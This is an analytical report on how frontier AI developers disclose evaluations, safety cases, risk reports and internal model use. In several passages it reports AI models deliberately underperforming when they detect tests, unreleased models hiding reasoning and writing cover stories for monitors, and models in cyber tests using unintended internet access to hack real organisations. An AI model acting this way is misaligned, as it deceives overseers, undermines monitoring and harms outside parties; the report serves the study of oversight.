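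Developers don't lose marks for leaving out dangerous details if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish its statement about them.

The pass mark is harder to defend. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies every applicable criterion. But omitting a forecast of the model's performance over the next few months matters much less than omitting which version was tested, and each omission lowers the score by one point. The list of unmet criteria is therefore more useful than the total score.

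### How three leading cards did

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, published between April and June 2025. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts marked most of the tests separately, and all three researchers then settled the differences. They also sent the marks to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

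| Card | Test | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols, open-ended questions | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | The best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The two best-reported tests | 5 of 19 each |

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card met the minimum for at least one test, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another's reporting. No card met the minimum for the other seven, which included providing a sample question, describing elicitation in enough detail, and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

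The sample question should be the easiest to supply, since a single question reveals little of a private test and OpenAI had published a redacted one in an earlier study. Commercial and security concerns may explain some of the silence about elicitation. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain what combination of results would have changed the model's risk level.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, the standard they used to grade the companies. They published it in August 2025, after all three cards had come out, so the companies could not have followed it. Three cards are also too few to establish how the industry reports its tests. But these were some of the best cards of their time, so the typical card was presumably worse.

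### One evaluation, marked

Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included an early variant of the SecureBio virology test. Seven of the applicable criteria show where its reporting was strong and where it was weak:

| Criterion | What Google reported | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Multiple choice with one correct answer | At least in part |
| Score | A chart comparing the model with others in the Gemini family | At least in part |
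| Uncertainty | Labelled confidence intervals | At least in part |
| Sample question and answer | None | No |
| Elicitation | Too little detail for the minimum | No |
| Human scores, or a reason for having none | Neither | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | None specified | No |

Reed and colleagues found that the test at least partly met 5 of the 19 applicable criteria. Each of the five is worth half a point or a full point, so the score is between 2.5 and 5 out of 19, or 13% to 26%.

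Google's chart of six chemical and biological tests left out human scores and showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added human experts to the chart, the model beat them on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. For someone worried about bioweapons, learning that a model is as good as an expert is very different from learning that it is better than the last model. If a developer compares each model only with the one before, its models can also pass the level of human experts without any single step looking large.

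The added comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, one that required them to find every correct answer. The chart therefore exaggerates Gemini's advantage on that test, and nobody can say by how much unless both take the same version.

### What developers report now

Cards have become longer since then. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has more than 90 pages, about a dozen of them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Those pages cover most of the topics in STREAM: threats, tests against the capability levels in Google's framework, further benchmarks, outside testing and a conclusion. An earlier section covers elicitation.

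It also covers whether the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly. The first version of STREAM has no criterion for this, though it probably should. If a model deliberately does badly when it detects a test, its score will be too low however hard the testers try.

Several conclusions in the Argon report need to be read alongside their definitions. For example, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that the model does not greatly speed up AI research as a whole. The value of that finding depends on how much acceleration would have counted as significant. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the capability levels. Google added a second set, "tracked capability levels", in April 2026, according to an update to an earlier post (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the Argon report covers both sets.

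xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers many of the same risks. It gives methods and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and it also deals with loss of control. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together. A reader should check which mode produced each result, because a team of agents may manage tasks that one agent cannot.

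OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. The revision clarified which alignment tests (tests of whether the model behaves as intended) OpenAI had built after training the model. This matters because a model may do well on tests that resemble its training and still behave badly elsewhere. OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Both points were just as relevant on the first day, but the dated change log at least lets readers see what the original version left out.

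OpenAI has a shorter overview too, which calls Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Google likewise published a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), alongside its long report. There is a case for publishing both. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) points out that benchmark results may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. The risk is that most people will read only the short version, and OpenAI's doesn't quantify "safer".

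*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines Meta's safety document for its Muse Spark model alongside cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The essay tests whether an outsider can trace a safety claim back to a measured behaviour and forward to the safeguards and the remaining risk. A long, candid document can still fail this test, leaving readers with the company's judgement and only part of the evidence.

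The evidence on Chinese developers is older. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared seven companies and found no reported chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek's R1, but more than ten for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

### Results for a different version

xAI ran all the tests in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on what it called "a near-final release checkpoint", meaning a saved version of the model from shortly before release. This is a reasonable practice, because tests take time and a developer that waited for the final version would have to delay the release or rush the tests. But "near-final" doesn't indicate how much changed afterwards. STREAM asks for an estimate of the difference, which can be brief. A developer could also repeat a few of the tests on the released version.

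Anthropic sells the same model with two levels of safeguards, so the meaning of an evaluation result depends on which version was tested. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A result for Fable indicates what the public can get from the model, while a result for Mythos is a better guide to what the model can do.

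The two are easy to confuse. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the announcement of the next version, notes that the scores for Fable are with safeguards on unless otherwise stated. Somebody who copied the scores without the note could easily underestimate the model.

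### Conclusions without a threshold

Safety frameworks usually define thresholds by real-world effects, such as significantly helping a novice make a weapon. Tests produce percentages, so a developer has to decide which percentages count as reaching the threshold, and may not disclose how it decided.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined how eight developers tested their models for biological risk. Public benchmarks were the most common kind of test, and models soon reached top scores on them. It was uncertain what a top score implied about the risk of bioweapons.

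Some developers have responded to this uncertainty by adding stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent, according to the *ChatGPT agent* card, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies were open about their doubts, but a reader would also want to know what result would have been good enough to avoid the stronger safeguards, particularly if the company later decides that a similar model can do without them.

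Uplift trials come closer to measuring what the thresholds describe. They estimate how much a model helps by comparing how people perform a task with and without it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to report such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

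With groups that small, one or two unusually able people could change the result. The task is also open to doubt, because many of the specialists McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought planning on paper was a poor substitute for laboratory work. STREAM's scoring doesn't yet cover uplift trials, so readers have to ask separately who took part, how the developer chose the task and what difference it would have considered alarming.

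### Late and missing cards

A model card is not always available when the model comes out. Google published its first, short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, about three weeks after opening the model to the public. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card put off the detailed report until the model was generally available. The version that Reed and colleagues assessed came out on 27 June, 94 days after the public got access.

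Google defended the delay, which British lawmakers later protested, by calling the first release experimental. But it also told Fortune that the model had been tested before release, so at least some results must have existed in March. Google could have published those with a note that more would follow.

When a developer publishes a model card late, people have to decide without it whether to use the model in its first weeks, and outsiders can't point out a weak test in time to affect the release. The harm is greater when people can download the model, because the developer can't take back the copies. Meta made Llama 4 available for download in April 2025. Its card was about as short as Google's first one, and safety experts criticised it too, as Fortune reported.

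Google did better with Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September, and Google made it available to everyone on 13 October. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the same date for Argon's card. However, it gives only one date for each card, and for older models this is usually the date of the latest update. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is dated 27 June 2025 and doesn't mention the earlier, shorter card.

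Some models never get a card. The same list has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released only as an experimental model, according to a footnote. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model. This may have been true, but OpenAI itself decided whether it had to write a report.

Google also told Fortune in 2025 that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". A governance expert quoted in the article worried that this would leave out variants trained further for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original. California's law now limits this practice by requiring a separate transparency report for each substantially modified model above the compute threshold.

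## Publishing the case that a model is safe

Even a complete and timely system card gives readers only test results and a conclusion. Readers also need the developer's reasoning to judge whether the conclusion follows from the results, and a safety case sets out that reasoning. Engineers in other dangerous industries have written safety cases for decades, but AI developers began recently and differ considerably in how much of the argument they let outsiders see.

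### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts from a top claim about a particular use of a particular model. "Our model is safe" would be a poor one, because nobody could say what would prove it false. Here is an invented case for a chatbot:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Offering this model in the company's own app, with filters on, does not significantly raise the chance that a novice makes a biological weapon |
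| Sub-claims | The filters block nearly all dangerous requests; thieves cannot take the model and run it without filters |
| Argument | A novice needs dozens of answers, so someone who gets past the filters once or twice still fails |
| Evidence | Testers spent 500 hours trying to beat the filters and got two useful answers; a security team tried to steal the model and failed |
| Assumptions | The filters run on every conversation; the testers were as skilled as real attackers |
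| Known gaps | Nobody tested requests split between several accounts |

The argument may take only a sentence, but the conclusion in this example depends almost entirely on it. Whether two useful answers in 500 hours is reassuring or alarming depends on whether a novice needs dozens or only two. A biologist could dispute the argument without seeing any of the test results.

The stated use matters just as much. If the company let people download the model, users could remove the filters. The company would then need a new safety case, even though the model and its scores had not changed.

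People who write a safety case for their own product have a stake in the conclusion, and even honest ones can overlook objections. Listing the known gaps helps, but an outside reader may find others.

### Why test scores are not enough

Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with this protection in May 2025, but the filters were off for some 133 million contractor chats over the next eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A published score for the filters could have been accurate throughout, because such a score measures how well filters work and doesn't show where they are switched on. A safety case would explicitly state the assumption that the filters run on every conversation, which would give somebody a reason to check it.

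Test scores came closer to being sufficient when models were weaker. If a model failed every relevant test, a developer could argue that it was incapable of serious harm, almost regardless of who used it or how. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) anticipates that this argument will stop working for sabotage by AI systems. The case "may initially be relatively simple" and rely on what models can't do, but later it will probably need some combination of limits on the model's access, monitoring, and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive. Each part needs its own support, and the case also needs an explanation of why the parts are enough together.

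### How much of the argument developers publish

A developer can disclose its safety case at three levels:

- A *full argument* includes the claims, the evidence and the reasoning that joins them, perhaps with passages removed. Readers can point to the step they reject.
- A *summary* gives the conclusion and the main results or reasons, but leaves readers to guess how they combine.
- A *bare statement* tells the public only that a safety case exists or that somebody has reviewed one.

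The three leading American developers were at different levels in early December 2026.

| Developer | What it promises | What it has published | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A public risk report every three to six months | A pilot report, two regular reports and several on individual models | Full argument, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind | Internal review of a safety case before general release | Long reports on individual models, and a safety case on one narrow risk | Mostly summary |
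| OpenAI | Internal review of safety cases | System cards, but apparently no safety case | Bare statement, alongside test results |

Anthropic has been publishing arguments of this kind since its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, where it concluded that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions was "very low, but not completely negligible" (Anthropic, 2025). The company later promised similar reports for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It explained that it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments needed to do this were "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

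Anthropic issued the first regular risk report in February 2026. In April it rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its rating to "low", which it repeated in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Readers can trace how the rating and the reasons for it changed across these documents, which they could not do if Anthropic had announced only that each model had passed its review.

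Google DeepMind adopted safety cases early. It defined one as "an assessable argument" that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level (Google DeepMind, 2025). It prepares one for a model that reaches a critical capability level, its framework's term for a dangerous threshold. The model goes on general release only if a "corporate governance body" reviews the argument and approves. This promise concerns an internal process, and it seems to leave room for an "experimental" release, like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, before any approval.

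In September 2025 Google DeepMind said that its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The public can read the results of such assessments in documents like the Gemini 4 Argon report, but usually not the safety case that the governance body approved. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, calls the new section on governance thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

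One notable exception is Google DeepMind's published safety case that a model lacks the abilities it would need for scheming, meaning secretly working against its developer. It is more explicit about its reasoning than most public justifications for releasing a model, and it lists some of its own weak points. Because it was public, outsiders could examine it in detail, and they raised new concerns that materially affected its scope and its use in decisions. In July 2025, Google was already planning to publish safety cases, but it doesn't yet seem to do so routinely.

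OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now requires staff to review the safety case before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release, but this doesn't in itself give outsiders access to it. No OpenAI safety case seems to be public so far, which is perhaps unsurprising only weeks after the announcement.

OpenAI's earlier process was also internal. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presented as an explanation of how its practices align with California and EU law (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach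 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A new promise to publish safety cases, even with redactions, would bring OpenAI close to Anthropic's level of disclosure.

### Anthropic's rules on publication and outside review

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public and some that only its staff use, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

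A report must describe the dangers Anthropic considered, the evidence about each model, and the safeguards and how well they work. It must also estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic has to disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its previous report, which gives it a reason to admit episodes like the missing filters. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that competitors create similar risks anyway, the report needs approval not only from the chief executive but also from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

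Anthropic promises in its policy to publish a public version of its Risk Report. It also commits to marking every redaction and trying to give a brief reason. In the February report, for instance, one entry in the table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]".

Anthropic's promise of outside review is weaker. The company says it will "work toward a practice" of seeking public reviews from outsiders who have seen the report with few or no redactions. It is obliged to get one only if both the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the redactions would keep readers of the public version from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with the conclusions.

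A heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold therefore needs no outside reviewer. Nor does an unredacted report on a model above it, presumably because any outsider can then review it. Anthropic is in effect treating private review as a substitute for public evidence, and requiring the substitute only for its most capable models. (An overview table in the policy lists outside review for such models without mentioning redactions, but a footnote explains that the table adds no separate commitments.)

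People inside Anthropic or its governing bodies decide whether each condition holds, with some checks. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version and can object. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any report.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, credits the reports with increasing transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. That seems right, although outsiders can do more with a developer's own argument than with its conclusion alone.

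### One risk report, step by step

Anthropic published its second regular report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report describes the company's models as of 15 July. Its most explicit argument is in the chapter on misalignment, which broadly means a model acting in ways that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critical commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the chapter's numbered claims and disputes several of them.

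Anthropic's main claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low. The claim applies only to current models, principally Claude Mythos 5 and the somewhat more capable Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic concentrates on eight pathways to catastrophe. In one, a model plants flaws in software to help later models, and in another, it copies itself to computers outside the company.

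The risk through these pathways has three parts: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (it shows up in a broad range of situations), and unknown misalignment that depends on a narrow context. For each part, Anthropic reasons as follows:

*risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

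Anthropic mostly describes these terms in words instead of numbers. For example, it accepts that the chance of known misalignment is high, because it has seen examples, but argues that the harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent most of it. For unknown pervasive misalignment, it relies mainly on the argument that the chance is very low.

The argument has eleven steps, counting three definitions and eight numbered claims. In the table, "public" means an outsider can check the step using public evidence. "Access" means a reviewer could largely settle it with Anthropic's records, systems or unreleased models. "Judgement" means two competent reviewers who had seen everything could still reasonably disagree.

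| Step | How to check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk is the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that nobody prevents | Public | True by definition |
| The risk through the eight pathways divides into the three parts above | Public | True by definition |
| Each part is the product of chance, harm and share not prevented | Public | True by definition |
| Claim 1: models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Access | Outsiders can't test Model 2 |
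| Claim 2: expected harm from known misalignment is low | Access | Needs records of how the models have misbehaved |
| Claim 3: unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Access | Relies on training records and internal experiments |
| Claim 4: expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Judgement | Rests largely on experience with earlier models |
| Claim 5: safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Access | A reviewer could test the monitoring |
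| Claim 6: safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Judgement | Concerns a problem that Anthropic has, by assumption, missed |
| Claim 7: the analysis of threats is sufficient | Judgement | Nobody can prove that a list of dangers is complete |
| Claim 8: risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Judgement | Depends partly on the motives of unknown people |

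That makes three public steps, four that need access and four matters of judgement. Some claims are mixed, and another reader might classify one or two of them differently. Claim 8, for example, also depends on how hard it would be to tamper with Anthropic's training, which a reviewer could investigate. But it would be hard to justify putting any of the eight numbered claims in the public group. The three public steps are the only ones an outsider can fully verify, and they are true by definition, so they would also be true of a careless developer.

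Claim 1 supports most of the others, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of them would fail if it were false. Anthropic has not seen its models plotting and treats this as evidence that they don't, but that inference holds only if the models would be bad at hiding plots. To show that they would be, Anthropic cites their poor results on tests of reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise the tests.

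Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance of hidden misalignment, a 5% chance that it would lead to catastrophe if nobody intervened, and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 in 10,000. If models could hide their intentions, the absence of warning signs would be weak evidence of alignment, and monitors would catch much less. Someone might then raise the chance of misalignment to 10% and the chance that the safeguards fail to 90%, which would make the risk 45 times higher.

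Outsiders can still find evidence against a claim that they couldn't confirm. To support Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try several times and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. Mowshowitz replies that in one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times, and that Anthropic didn't notice until it searched its records after events at OpenAI. Claim 5 could still be true, because Anthropic may monitor staff use better than it monitors tests, but it now has to explain why its monitoring of staff use is better.

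The final rating also involves judgement. Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support "very low" but chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", and notes that none of these terms seems to have a strict definition. Without strict definitions, two people could agree on every step and still give different ratings.

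Mowshowitz found the arguments weaker than he expected and was slightly less confident that the risk was low after reading them. He still welcomed the report because Anthropic had disclosed a good deal that it didn't have to.

### Whether the evidence should be public

If half the numbered claims are matters of judgement, it is not obvious what an auditor of this report would check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) sees this as a problem for the whole field. Cotra works at the evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

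A financial auditor checks a company's books against agreed rules. Cotra argues that nothing comparable exists for the risk of losing control of AI. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Most companies' safety claims are also too general to prove or disprove. An auditor who declares a company's safety case adequate is therefore largely giving an opinion, which others can't judge without seeing the evidence.

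Cotra concludes that producing much more evidence about the risk, and publishing as much of it as possible, matters more than verifying today's claims. Publication would show competitors which safety methods work, because social and legal obstacles make it hard for them to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. Readers could also tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones.

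Anthropic concedes in its policy that one company's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing risk reports.

The case for private review is that trusted people can judge evidence that would be dangerous or damaging to publish. Some such evidence bears directly on the August report. Anthropic disclosed roughly what share of its models' activity it monitors, and acknowledged that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps. A precise description of those gaps would help readers assess Claim 5, but it might also help a future model trained on public text to evade monitoring. Even Mowshowitz, who criticised the report at length, declined to explain one doubt about Claim 8 in public.

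METR has also shown that a reviewer with private access can publicly contradict a company. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought the model could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that would not be obvious from the tests. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that rating.

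This disagreement also supports Cotra's point. Anthropic thought its argument was sufficient, but METR, which had seen the report and extra material, did not. Readers can judge part of the dispute from the public evidence, but have to decide whom to trust on the rest. METR's published criticism is easier to believe than praise would be, because reviewers who want to be invited back have a reason to be favorable.

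Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property will require some redactions. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out the prompts and code. The disagreement is therefore about which parts of a safety case can safely depend on private review.

Private reviewers can do most of the checking for the claims marked "access". Whether monitors catch misbehaviour planted by a tester is a question of fact, and a competent reviewer can report the answer without publishing a guide to evading the monitors. One METR staff member looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones, though Anthropic said none was as severe as those it already knew about.

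Private review adds much less to the claims marked "judgement". No confidential record can establish that eight pathways cover every important danger, and a larger readership is more likely to think of a ninth. The reasoning behind these claims is also easier to publish, because it seldom depends on trade secrets or dangerous details. Cotra's argument is therefore more persuasive about the reasoning in a safety case than about the raw evidence for its safeguards.

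When evidence stays private, a reviewer should say which claims it supports and whether it would change a reader's mind. Anthropic's policy already requires something similar: reviewers must state whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with the report. But the policy did not require such a review of the August report, because Anthropic judged that its models were still below the threshold for automating research, and the Trust had not asked for one.

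## Disclosing internal use and incidents

Anthropic's August report is unusual because it covers a model that the company doesn't plan to release. Most safety documents, including the transparency reports that state laws require, are published when a model is released. Until then, a developer can use the model to write its software, run its experiments and produce training data for the next model without publishing anything about it.

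A later system card fills only part of the gap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that a card may cover only how internal models helped build the model it describes. Work that isn't tied to a release, such as continuing research, may go unreported. Outsiders then don't know how far the internal models are ahead of the public ones, what jobs they do, how long they work unsupervised, or whether anyone checks the results. A flaw that an internal model introduces into code or training data, accidentally or not, could carry over into public models.

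### How far ahead the internal models are

Some information about internal use and incidents has come out through the press. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. In internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them.

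Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources and gave no test results, so readers can't tell whether "far more powerful" means a few months of progress or a few years. Neither company disputed the account in the replies that Mills quotes or summarises. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic mathematician had also just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The proof is direct evidence of what such models can do, but it doesn't show whether the company can control the model that found it.

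According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, every disclosure duty that depends on release would not apply to their most capable models.

### What developers could disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues propose fifteen disclosures, in four categories, covering any model that does "privileged" work inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure. The usual definition of internal use includes only models that nobody outside the developer can use, but theirs also includes publicly available models. The broader definition seems right, because a public model with access to the company's training systems can do damage there that it couldn't do in a customer's chat window.

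| Category | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research; internal models' share of the computing used to run models inside the company; areas where they are clearly more capable than public models |
| Usage | The kinds of task they do; how long they work without human steering, from seconds to days; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how |
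| Safety mitigations | The safeguards in place; how the developer has tried to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how well people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviours the developer looks for and what it plans to do about them; how it reviews and updates its practices; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

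Developers already publish some information about their internal use of models. Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before allowing wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. For more sensitive items, Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators, though how well this works depends on the item.

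The share of computing that goes to internal models is useful to know because models usually perform better with more computing, and because a rapid rise in the share suggests that AI is taking over more of the research. But the figure could also reveal a company's strategy, and rivals who saw it jump might speed up their own automation. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a normalised figure instead of raw quantities, which would hide how many chips a company has but still show the trend. For figures that might start a race, they recommend confidential disclosure, which is probably the better choice here because the trend itself could have that effect.

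If a developer reports that it tried to fool its own monitors, outsiders have more reason to trust the monitors, and experts may spot weaknesses the developer missed. But a precise account of what worked would help an attacker or a misaligned model. The suggested safeguard is to publish a redacted account and give the full results to a trusted reviewer through the kind of secure channel that financial auditors use. The public loses fairly little this way, because knowing that a monitor failed matters more to most readers than knowing how it was fooled.

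Developers have a less respectable reason to withhold the share of training changes that a human expert reviews. Their main risk in disclosing it is that a low figure would look bad. The figure would show where an error or sabotage could enter the next model unnoticed, and it would reveal little that a rival could use. Charnock and colleagues include it among their four priorities, which they expect to bring large benefits with few drawbacks, but they also suggest that it may belong in private reports to regulators. Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments does not exempt information because it is embarrassing, and a figure as low as 5% would give the public more reason to know.

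The other priorities are the behaviours a developer looks for and how it plans to respond to them, the main differences in capability between its internal and public models, and the safeguards in place. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in each system card.

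They acknowledge that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later hold a false report against them. That seems optimistic. Regulators can do this only if somebody discovers that the report is false, which is much less likely when nobody outside the developer can test the model.

### What authorities receive

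An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments of internal models. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, lists the removal of this requirement among the changes legislators made to address opposition to the bill. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Instead of publishing the risk assessments, developers send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, though they can set another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

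Californians can therefore read in a company's framework how it plans to manage the risk from internal use, but not what it found.

A reasonable argument for confidentiality is that a developer can be more candid with an office that can't publish what it reads. But the law doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so a developer could send a page of reassurance. The analysis also describes annual reports to legislators about safety incidents and whistleblowers but mentions none about internal use. Legislators passed the law partly to gather evidence, but they may see very little of what is collected about the most capable models.

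The EU Code of Practice requires more detail in one respect. As Charnock and colleagues note, each model report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code also requires signatories to report serious incidents that occur at any point in a model's life. But the developer sends the model report to the AI Office only when the model is about to go on the market, and by then it may have used the model internally for months. If the developer never puts the model on the market, the office may never get a report.

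### How the 2026 break-ins became public

The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed all happened during the kind of test it runs before release, and one involved an internal research model. Anthropic describes that model as roughly equal to Claude Mythos 5 in capabilities. Without the disclosure, the public might not have heard about it.

In each test, Anthropic gave the model a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a machine at a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but an error in the test environment, built by a company called Irregular, had left the models connected to the internet, and they attacked real organisations. Meta blamed the same kind of error by Irregular for a break-in by one of its own models.

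| | Anthropic: three break-ins | Anthropic: fourth break-in | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Muse Spark |
| When it happened | April 2026 or later | January 2026 | Not disclosed |
| When the developer knew | 24 July | August | Not disclosed |
| Who heard first | Irregular and the affected organisations, on 27 July | Affected parties, on an undisclosed date | Not disclosed |
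| When the public knew | 30 July, from Anthropic | 9 September, from Anthropic | By 5 August, from The Information |
| What the developer left out | Victims' names, exact dates, most transcripts | Victims' names, detailed analysis | Victim's name, all dates, extent of the damage |

Anthropic acted quickly once it began looking for incidents. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face hack prompted the search. Anthropic started on 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity tests that day, and identified three incidents on 24 July. It contacted the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July, although it had not yet managed to reach one of the three organisations. The other two had not noticed the attacks before Anthropic contacted them.

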